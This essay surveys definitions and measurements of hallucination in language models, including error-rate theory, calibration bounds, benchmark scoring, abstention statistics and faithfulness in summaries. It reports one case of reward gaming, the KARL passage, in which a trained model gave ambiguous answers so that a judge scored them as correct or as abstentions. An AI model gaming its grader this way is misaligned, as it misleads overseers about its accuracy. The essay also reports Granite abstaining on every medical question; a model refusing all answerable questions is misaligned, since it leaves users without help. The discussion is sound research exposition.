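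The solution is to let errors continue at a rate that falls to zero. At steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the algorithm in the example can also output the smallest unused number that isn't a power of 2. If K is some Pₙ, almost all of these extra guesses are false, but there are only 100 of them in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million. Their share of the output therefore falls from 1% to 0.1% and continues towards zero. If K contains every positive integer, the algorithm now outputs at least half of the numbers on time.

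Ganju and colleagues found a randomised algorithm that achieves a timely density of 1/2 for every countable collection, provided the deadline for the nth string grows faster than any fixed multiple of n. They also showed that, in the worst case, any algorithm with a positive timely density must make a number of errors at least comparable to the number of deadlines that have passed. If the deadline for the nth string is step 10n, one deadline passes every ten steps, so the error rate couldn't fall to zero.

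This is a good argument against requiring zero errors for every purpose. An algorithm can meet that standard only by waiting for evidence, and the wait can be so long that the algorithm's breadth is of no practical use.

### How much error some languages require

Panigrahi and colleagues also allow errors to continue forever, but they vary the permitted rate. An algorithm generates at rate β if the share of steps with a wrong output is at most β in the limit.

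Even β = 0 is less strict than allowing only finitely many errors. Their example is a tree in which every node has two branches below it and a node at depth d holds d strings. Each candidate language consists of the strings along one endless path from the top. When the adversary shows a string from a node, all of that node's strings must belong to K, so the algorithm can safely output another of them. The adversary can force an error only when it has just shown the last string in a node.

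To use up m nodes, the adversary must show at least 1 + 2 + ... + m strings, since in this version of the game it can't repeat a string. The algorithm therefore makes at most 99 errors in the first 5,000 steps and at most 999 in the first 500,000, and the share of errors tends to zero. But the adversary can keep causing errors forever, because each time it uses up a node, it can continue down a branch that doesn't contain the algorithm's latest guess.

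For every β above 0 and up to 1, Panigrahi and colleagues built a collection for which β is the lowest error rate an algorithm can achieve. The collection for β = 1 consists of all infinite sets of positive integers. The adversary can always show a number larger than any that either side has used, so the algorithm is never right.

Panigrahi and colleagues show that accepting more errors sometimes gains an algorithm no breadth at all. If the candidates are all the sets of positive integers that contain every power of 2, an algorithm can avoid errors altogether by outputting powers of 2, but no rate of error lets it guarantee a positive density. More generally, for every error rate β above 0 and every density up to 1/2, some collection allows exactly that combination, and an algorithm can't improve either number even by giving up entirely on the other. They leave open whether more errors allow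 more breadth for some other collections.

These collections are all uncountable, so they include languages that no computer program could recognise. For countable collections, a model needs to make only finitely many errors unless there are deadlines. So although the hierarchy shows that the error rate is a meaningful quantity in the theory, it is weak evidence about how often a chatbot has to err.

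An algorithm's error rate depends on whether we count steps or distinct strings. Suppose that in 10,000 steps an algorithm outputs 100 different falsehoods once each, and repeats 50 truths that the adversary hasn't yet shown in the other 9,900. Only 1% of its steps are wrong, but two thirds of its distinct outputs are false. The first figure is more relevant to someone who reads the outputs as they come, and the second to someone who collects them in a database without duplicates. Panigrahi and colleagues remove the difference by forbidding repetition, and find a similar hierarchy of rates.

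### What a rate leaves out

A rate fixes the main flaw of the support definition. It distinguishes a model that outputs "9 is prime" 1% of the time from one that outputs it 90% of the time, and it can show whether a softmax model improves with training.

The hallucination rate does not measure the breadth of a model's outputs or their value. A model that only ever says "2 is prime" gets a perfect score. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) applies generation in the limit to mathematics and separates valuable statements from trivial ones. A program that listed inequalities such as 17 < 18 forever would never hallucinate, but its output would be useless to mathematicians.

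A single rate can also hide large differences between subjects. Suppose 90% of a model's statements are sums, which it always gets right, and 10% are about what people ate for lunch, half of which it makes up. Its overall rate is 5%. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by giving a separate bound for each kind of fact.

The most serious omission is how much harm an error does. Two models could both have a hallucination rate of 1%, one because it gives the wrong year for some films and the other because it doubles the dose of some medicines. One could give each false string x a cost c(x) and calculate the expected cost of an output:

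expected cost = the sum of p(x) × c(x) over all strings x outside K

If every falsehood has a severity of 1, the sum of each falsehood's probability times its severity is the hallucination rate. If severities differ, a very rare error can matter more than a common one. A falsehood with a probability of 1% and a severity of 1 adds 0.01 to the total, while one with a probability of one in a million and a severity of 100,000 adds 0.1. Someone has to decide how bad each error would be, because the support, the truth set and the model's probabilities don't determine it. The answer depends on who reads the output and whether they check it.

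## A question about a birthday

A wrong birthday shows clearly what a model does when it lacks a fact. In May 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

"I don't know" would have been an acceptable answer each time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains in two steps why models tend to give a date instead. The initial training on text pushes models towards such errors, and the usual way of marking tests discourages developers from removing them. Both steps depend on how one counts an abstention, which is difficult to decide under the support definition.

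### Valid answers and errors

If the answer has to be a date in a fixed format and we ignore leap years, the valid set V_c for the birthday question contains the correct date and "I don't know". The set of errors E_c contains the other 364 dates.

The framework covers errors of every kind, including "Greatings. How kan eye help?", which few people would call a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reserve that word for plausible falsehoods. To apply their results to hallucination, they count a plausible response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. A biography with one false sentence then counts the same as a biography with ten, though they concede that it would be natural to recognise degrees.

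### From writing an answer to judging one

A model that writes only valid answers must, in effect, be able to tell valid answers from errors. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning the language model into a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Half of the items it has to sort are valid pairs of a prompt and a response, drawn from the source of the training text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half pair a prompt with one of its errors, picked at random. The classifier accepts a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of errors for any prompt. Their theorem is

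err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

- err is the model's error rate, the probability that it responds with an error to a prompt drawn at random.
- err_iiv is the share of items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- max|V_c| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses the classifier accepts and the total probability that the source gives to the same responses.

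Suppose the only prompt asks for one person's birthday. The source gives the correct date 60% of the time and "I don't know" 40% of the time, but the date happens to be missing from the training text. The model has learned to answer "I don't know" 40% of the time, and otherwise it picks one of the 365 dates at random.

The threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The model gives each date a probability of about 0.16%, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the correct one, and accepts only "I don't know". Its one mistake is to reject the correct date, which makes up 60% of the valid half of the items. So err_iiv is 30%. The model and the source both abstain 40% of the time, so δ is zero. The theorem gives

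err ≥ 2 × 0.3 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.595

The true error rate is 0.6 × 364/365, or about 0.598, so the bound is very close. The table compares this model with three others that answer the same question.

| Model's response | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" 40% of the time, otherwise a random date | 30% | 0 | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| A random date every time | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
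| "I don't know" every time | 30% | 0.6 | None | 0% |
| "3 July" every time, which is wrong | 50.1% | 1 | None | 100% |

The last two models are badly calibrated, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

The factor of 2 arises because valid responses and errors each make up only half of the items. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/364 under the model but makes up 1/728 of the items, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. For valid responses that the classifier wrongly rejects, the argument uses calibration. In the example, the correct date accounts for 60% of what the source produces. If δ is small, the model must also give about 60% of its probability to responses below the threshold. At most two of those are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/364, so nearly all of the 60% goes to errors.

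Initial training tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, slightly raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold together can reduce the training penalty. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will usually learn to make it.

Adding abstentions to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem. In the example, 40% of the source's answers were abstentions, and the model was still wrong almost every time it gave a date. The theorem also extends the earlier bound based on monofacts to cover prompts and abstentions.

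### Marking that rewards a guess

The theorem allows later training to reduce errors if the model becomes less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers measure success. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, award one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so a guess never scores lower than an abstention. A date picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

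Nine of the ten influential benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair response with hallucinations.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four other popular benchmarks never reward abstaining either, and notes that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, while a blind guess at the title of a dissertation earns practically nothing, so the incentive to guess the title is weak unless the model has some idea of the answer.

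Kalai and colleagues propose adding a *confidence target* t to each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows what happens to an answer that is 60% likely to be correct.

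| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but this is a slip, since 0.75/0.25 is 3.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They added a safeguard to four models in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. DeepSeek would have failed this check because it gave three different birthdays.

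The safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, though, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score on the same responses from 0.05 to 0.28.

When Kalai and colleagues wrote the marking scheme into each question, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds, because there the safeguard chose the better of the two answers and never abstained. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

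Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) takes the opposite approach in testing products that answer questions from a collection of documents. A wrong answer loses 4 points, so a product should answer only if it is at least 80% confident, but the questions don't state the penalty or the threshold. The test shows how the products behave as sold, but it can also penalise a product for using a different threshold, which may be reasonable when the question states none.

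This is good evidence that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but weaker evidence that they are the main reason hallucinations persist. To establish the second claim, we would need to know how developers choose between versions of a model.

### How often models err and abstain

Models with similar accuracy can make very different numbers of errors. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but made almost four times as many errors. With instructions that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. It had therefore abstained earlier on some questions that it could guess correctly.

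*KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar contrast between two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of them and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often.

The testing company Artificial Analysis maintains a benchmark that tests the strongest models on difficult factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By autumn 2026, the best score was 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

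Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got that score, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers. The table shows the rounded share of each kind of response, with some shares calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

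Fable scores higher if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but Carbon scores higher if the penalty is more than about half a point per wrong answer, assuming that both models keep giving the same answers.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct. This gives 11% for Carbon and about 69% for Fable. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the correct one, but it can mislead anyone who takes it for the chance of a false answer. A model that answered 999 of 1,000 questions correctly and the last one wrongly would have a rate of 100%.

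News reports often reduce such results to a single ranking. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, presented Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has a higher net score than Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, but Artificial Analysis lists a lower hallucination rate for Argon (4%).

### Is "I don't know" true?

Applying the support definition to any of these models requires first deciding whether "I don't know" belongs to the truth set. If it does, a model that always answers "I don't know" counts as perfect. If it doesn't, a model can hallucinate by admitting ignorance, which seems absurd.

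Some models come close to always abstaining. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's benchmark, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. When it didn't answer correctly, it almost always abstained or gave only a partial answer.

Training can also produce such a model by accident. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions and rewarded them for saying "I don't know". With the largest reward, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41.0% of the questions and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, while Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question. Granite is the better model under the support definition, but it is useless to anyone with a medical question.

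"I don't know" can be true of one speaker and false of another, so its meaning alone doesn't settle whether it belongs to the truth set. Gekhman and colleagues found cases where the correct answer seemed to be identifiable from a model's internal state, although the model almost never produced it. If such a model does know the answer, its "I don't know" is false, while the same words from a model that never encountered the fact are true. A single truth set for all models can't classify both correctly, because the two models produce the same string. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by counting abstentions as valid.

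### Lucky guesses and hedged errors

Suppose 365 models have no information about a person's birthday. Each always answers with a date, and no two give the same one. Under the support definition, 364 of them hallucinate and one does not, although all are guessing.

Measuring an error rate over many questions removes most of this luck. If a model guesses the birthdays of 3,650 people it has no information about, it will get about ten right, and its error rate will be about 99.7%. But each of the ten correct answers still counts as no worse than an answer the model had good evidence for, and the people who asked can't tell the difference.

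Hedges cause the opposite problem. Suppose the correct date is 9 October, and one model answers "3 July" while another answers "Possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure". If we judge only the date, both answers are false, even though the second gives the reader a reason to check. The second answer may well be true if we judge the whole sentence, since it presents 3 July only as a possibility, but then a model could avoid hallucinating by putting "possibly" in front of everything.

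*KARL* (2026) describes training in which a language model judged each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the verdicts determined the reward. The trained model learned to give ambiguous answers, which the judge could count as correct if they included the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't. This let the model avoid the penalty for errors. *KARL* prevents this by first searching for fixed phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining answers to the judge.

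A less specific answer is often better than a hedged one. "Sometime in autumn" is a true answer to the question about Kalai's birthday and gives the user some information. It would get no credit under right-or-wrong marking, although the support definition would rightly count it as true.

### Should the definition include confidence?

Some researchers define hallucination by what a model was entitled to claim. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the share of cases in which a model answered when it should have abstained. One of its tests used 100 questions for which the model received no supporting text, and the correct response to each was to abstain. A model that answered them all would have a hallucination rate of 100% even if every answer were true.

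The best reason to define hallucination this way is that a lucky guess and a wrong guess come from the same habit. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know about that habit, and a single true answer doesn't reveal it. A confident falsehood can also do more harm, because people are more likely to act on a dose or a legal citation given without a warning.

One objection is that calibration and truth are separate properties. Kalai and colleagues give two examples in their 2026 paper. A model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated. A model that always answers correctly but reports 0% confidence each time never hallucinates, even though its calibration is the worst possible. Neither property can be inferred from the other, so a definition that merged them would make it unclear which one had failed.

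The objection seems right about the definition. If a true sentence could be a hallucination, evaluators could no longer find hallucinations by checking facts. They would need to know how sure the model was, which is hard to measure. But the objection doesn't show that confidence is unimportant. A good evaluation would report how often a model is wrong, how often it guesses, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

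### Scoring the appropriateness of an answer

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) try to do this with a measure that uses 3,000 questions a model should usually decline to answer or answer only with a warning. A quarter of the questions concern invented people, places and other things, a quarter events after the model's training data ended, and a quarter obscure facts. The rest each ask about a document with the answer removed.

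A set of fixed rules sorts each response into one of four groups: abstentions, hedges, unqualified correct answers and unqualified wrong answers. Three scores, each between 0 and 1, follow from this:

- Restraint is the share of responses that are abstentions or hedges.
- Hallucination resistance is the share of responses that are not unqualified wrong answers.
- Calibration measures how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives an unqualified answer.

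The overall score weights these at 30%, 45% and 25%. Şenol and colleagues chose the weights in advance because they consider an unqualified falsehood the worst outcome, and they say other uses may need different weights. In August 2026 they tested models with extended reasoning switched off. The fourteen models in the main analysis had overall scores from 0.31 to 0.81, and the table shows four of these models.

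| Model | Restraint | Hallucination resistance | Calibration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

GPT-5.4-mini showed little restraint, but it ranked second of the fourteen models in calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Gemma 4 31B showed twice as much restraint and had the worst calibration. Across all the models, the correlation between restraint and calibration was 0.33, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.67. The result is consistent with the two being separate properties, but can't establish that they are.

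This measure treats the difficult cases above differently from the support definition. A model that always abstains gets no overall score, because there are no answers from which to calculate its calibration. The measure penalizes a hedged error less than an unqualified one. It counts a lucky guess at a value missing from a document as wrong, because nothing in the document could have justified the guess.

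But the measure can't distinguish luck from knowledge on questions about obscure facts. The models gave unqualified correct answers to 23.6% of these questions, presumably because they knew some of the facts, and each such answer lowered their restraint score.

Hedges are also a weak point, because the automatic rules were particularly poor at recognising them. Two people independently sorted a sample of 560 responses into the four groups, and their agreement was 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The agreement between the rules and the final human labels was only 0.41. On average, the rules underestimated restraint by about 0.14. The ranking is more reliable than the scores, because no model moved by more than three places when Şenol and colleagues recalculated the sample's overall scores with the human labels.

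A high restraint score could mean that a model refuses too much. Şenol and colleagues checked this for the questions about documents by putting the missing values back, and the models then answered 99.2% of those questions correctly. They did not run this check for the other three kinds of question.

Models that did well on invented things also tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Their scores on the documents weren't clearly related to any of these. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, came tenth of the fourteen on invented things but first on recognising that a document didn't contain the answer.

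## A summary that adds a true fact

In the test by Şenol and colleagues, a model that supplied a value missing from a document counted as wrong even if the value was true. Summaries raise the same problem. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London but didn't give the year of the election. The journalist's one-sentence summary and a language model's summary both correctly gave the year as 2016.

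*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls "2016" a hallucination in both summaries because nothing in the article supports it. The support definition, with K as the facts of the world, compares the summary with those facts instead of the article, so adding a true fact is never a hallucination.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is *faithful* if a given source supports it, and *factual* if it agrees with the facts. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls this distinction common and defines hallucination relative to the source.

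Neither property implies the other. Suppose an article correctly states that Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but wrongly gives her birthplace as Paris instead of Warsaw.

| Statement in the summary | Faithful? | Factual? | Hallucination, judged by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Curie won the 1911 chemistry prize" | Yes | Yes | None |
| "Curie was born in Paris" | Yes | No | None |
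| "Curie shared the 1903 physics prize" | No | Yes | Extrinsic |
| "Curie was born in Warsaw" | No | Yes | Intrinsic |
| "Curie was born in Kraków" | No | No | Intrinsic |

An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, while an *extrinsic* one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Under these definitions, a summary hallucinates if it corrects a mistake in the source but not if it repeats the mistake.

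Maynez and colleagues originally separated intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations slightly differently, by where the material comes from. They defined an intrinsic hallucination as one that misuses information in the source. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President but never connects them, "President Obama" in the summary is an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true and doesn't contradict the article.

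Many researchers still judge summaries only against the source. *HALoGEN* (2025), a test of hallucination in several kinds of task, counts unfaithful statements in summaries as hallucinated even when they are correct. In an example from the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail the reference text doesn't mention. The survey calls the addition an extrinsic hallucination but notes that such additions are often accurate.

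### What annotators found in 2020

Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from language models and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article and marked any words the article didn't support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common.

Annotators then judged whether each of the models' hallucinated summaries was true as a whole, using the article, Wikipedia and Google. The last column of the table gives the share of all summaries that were unfaithful but which all three annotators judged true.

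| Source of the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not tested |

By this standard, the journalists hallucinated more often than two of the four models. This is because the "summary" of a BBC article is its opening sentence, which often contains details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Maynez and colleagues assumed these summaries were factual and didn't check them. Three quarters of the journalists' opening sentences contain hallucinations under this definition, so it clearly measures something other than error.

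However, most of the models' additions were false. BertS2S, the only one of the four models pretrained on a large body of general text, did best, but annotators agreed that its summary was true in only about one in ten of the cases where it hallucinated. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. This probably overstates how many individual additions were false, because one false detail made the whole summary false. For example, the model that correctly added "2016" also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin". Disagreement among the annotators also counted against a summary.

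Maynez and colleagues argue that hallucinations are acceptable in a summary if they improve it and agree with both the document and background knowledge. But they note that researchers had reached no consensus on this.

These models are now of historical interest, and their main fault may be less common in newer ones. *HALoGEN* sorted a sample of 100 unfaithful statements from newer models, leaving out unclear cases, and found only 17 extrinsic ones. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of them.

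### Checking newer summaries against the world

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five much stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It used five collections of texts, one in 24 languages. Four automatic methods split each summary into separate claims and searched for evidence outside the source. On all four, the human summaries scored higher on average than the models' summaries, by 0.04 to 0.13.

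Checking against the source alone changed the result for one collection, SciNews, which contains popular summaries of scientific papers. The human summaries there scored below the average of the five models, but their scores recovered when the checkers could use outside knowledge. The SciNews instructions invited explanations of technical terms, which a scientific paper may not contain, while the instructions for the other four collections forbade any information absent from the source.

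Liu and colleagues suggest that people more often add true background, while models more often make things up. The SciNews result is consistent with that explanation, but we can't tell from average scores why anyone added a particular fact. The result is better evidence that the instructions partly determine whether an addition is a fault.

### Training data as the standard

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input, and treats factuality as a separate problem. Its examples concern the Summer Olympics, as of December 2024.

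| Question | Answer | True? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the latest Summer Olympics? (training data end in September 2023) | 2021, in Tokyo | No | No |
| When was the latest Summer Olympics? | It took place in Cape Town | No | Yes, extrinsic |
| According to this document, which puts the 2024 Games on Mars, where were they? | Paris | Yes | Yes, intrinsic |

The argument for this definition is that it separates failures that need different remedies. A model can avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know", but that doesn't give an outdated model the new information it needs.

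The definition is hard to apply because few people outside the company that trained a model know exactly what was in its training data. Bang and colleagues base some questions on Wikipedia, which they assume most models have seen, and ask others about invented things that no training data could describe. A more basic problem is that they don't count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A model trained on text saying that the Earth is round and text saying that it is flat could assert either without hallucinating.

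It is also unclear whether the definition counts the true "2016" as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues describe content that the input doesn't support as an intrinsic hallucination, which would include "2016". But an addition that the input neither supports nor refutes is an extrinsic hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the training data, and "2016" presumably isn't.

### Hallucination and omission as logical relations

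*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) compares outputs with inputs more exactly by examining which statements follow logically from which. The analysis starts with programs that express all the information in a database entry as text. One entry describes x as a restaurant with Italian food and low prices.

Van Deemter builds on a proposal by Dušek and Kasner that pairs hallucination with omission. A text contains a hallucination if it doesn't follow from the input, and an omission if the input doesn't follow from the text.

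| Text | Follows from the input? | Does the input follow from it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" | Yes | Yes | Match |
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | Yes | No | Omission |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | No | Yes | Hallucination |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | No | No | Both |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | No | No | Both |

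Dušek and Kasner's scheme can't distinguish the last two texts, although only the one about a Norwegian restaurant contradicts the input. The division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination separates them, but it puts "x is a veggie restaurant" in the same class as "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", although only the first omits information from the input. Van Deemter therefore combines the two schemes by also checking, when neither the input nor the text follows from the other, whether they contradict each other.

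The pairing has the same form as validity and breadth, but with possible situations instead of strings. A text follows from the input if it is true in every situation where the input is true. Suppose the input is "The temperature is above 22 degrees". "Above 21" follows, because every temperature above 22 is also above 21, but it omits information. "Above 23" is a hallucination, because the temperature could be 22.5. "Below 25" is a hallucination and also omits information, and "below 22" contradicts the input.

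In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. A self-contradictory text, such as one about "a veggie steak restaurant", therefore omits nothing, whatever the input was. If the input contradicts itself, every text follows from it, so no text can contain a hallucination. Van Deemter notes that this would be a problem for anyone who treated all the data behind a model's answer as its input, since such data tend to be inconsistent. *HalluLens* has the same problem if "consistent with the training data" means following from the data as a whole.

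The scheme is also hard to apply to ordinary language. It is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees, and a literal checker might count "wall-to-wall sunshine" as a hallucination because the weather data mention no walls. The scheme doesn't measure how much a text adds or leaves out. It also doesn't account for a change of subject, so it puts "The cat is on the mat" in the same category as "x is a veggie restaurant".

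The analysis fits a summary only partly. A faithful summary should follow from its source, but not the other way round, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. An open question has no source, so we have to ask whether the answer is true and informative enough. Van Deemter points out that it may be impossible to settle either question objectively for a political essay, for example.

### Scoring what a reply leaves out

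Omissions can do more harm than false statements. Van Deemter's example is a weather forecast that doesn't mention an approaching hurricane. Everything in the forecast may be true, but listeners will reasonably infer that no hurricane is coming.

Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, scored hallucinations and omissions separately in chatbots' replies about mental health. One of their examples of a hallucination is a reply that recommends "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that doesn't exist. In their example of an omission, a chatbot suggests that someone with thoughts of self-harm talk to a friend or relative, but doesn't mention a crisis line, emergency services or professional help.

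The labellers included clinicians, healthcare administrators, patients and carers. Three people from different groups judged each reply, and a senior expert resolved disagreements. They found hallucinations in 87 of 4,418 replies (1.97%) and omissions in 124 of 3,368 (3.68%). The two sets of replies were separate, so the figures don't show how often a reply has both faults.

A judge that detects one fault may miss the other. When GPT-5 judged the replies, it found 72% of the omissions but only 15% of the hallucinations. Only 24% of the replies it flagged for omissions really had one. People also found the task hard. In a separate test, 55 annotators averaged an F1 score of 0.536, even after Hussain and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 0.2. Licensed mental health providers averaged 0.426, and members of the general public averaged 0.667. The labels are therefore less certain than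 the exact percentages suggest.

Some medical researchers report hallucination and omission rates side by side. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compares a single model with a system of several cooperating models for recommending stroke treatment. The system reduced hallucinations from 33.6% to 20.6% and omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%, so the drop in hallucinations did not come from leaving more out. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, also separates hallucinations from other inaccuracies. According to the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Different models and tasks may explain much of that range, but the rates are hard to compare unless researchers state what they counted.

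Omitting a fact from a reply is different from lacking breadth. A softmax model without truncation has full breadth, yet it might leave out the crisis line's number almost every time it replies to the message about self-harm. The truth set doesn't reveal this fault either, because it contains the number along with countless facts that don't belong in the reply. Someone has to decide which facts a good reply must include.

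The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats incompleteness as a problem distinct from hallucination. In its example, a model's answer mentions four steps for changing a flat tyre but explains only two.

### A reference world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, which its authors revised in June 2026, tries to cover all these standards with one scheme. It asks evaluators to specify three things:

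- The *reference world* W determines what is true for the task. It can be a document, a database, the state of a game or the facts of the real world.
- The *view* V determines which part of that world the model can observe.
- The *conflict policy* P determines which source wins if sources disagree.

The evaluator then divides a response y into its separate claims, C(y). Given the input x, a truth function T labels each claim c as true, false or unknown. The response hallucinates if and only if

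T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

Errors of planning or incentive don't count.

The paper opens with a passage that states, "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Whether this reply is a hallucination depends on the reference world and on which source overrides the other. If the passage is the reference world and overrides everything else, the claim that Holmes has no real address is false, so the reply is a hallucination. If the real world is the reference and its facts override the passage, the reply is true. The answer "221B Baker Street" gets the opposite verdict in each case.

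The scheme makes the disagreement explicit but doesn't resolve it, because someone still has to decide whether the user was asking about the story or the real world.

Whether the true year "2016" counts as a hallucination also depends on how the reference world is defined. If the article is the only reference, the year is unknown, because the article neither supports nor contradicts it, and so it is not a hallucination. To call it a hallucination, as Maynez and colleagues do, one has to add a rule that anything absent from the article is false. The paper's own example of a summary includes such a rule. The definition can therefore reproduce the older one only by labelling a true fact false in the reference world.

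The paper acknowledges that there is no single correct way to divide a response into claims. It also notes that open questions have no complete reference world, so evaluators have to choose a limited source, such as Wikipedia on a certain date. People may also disagree about which source should take priority when two conflict. The paper accepts that evaluators would then be testing agreement with a chosen reference rather than absolute truth.

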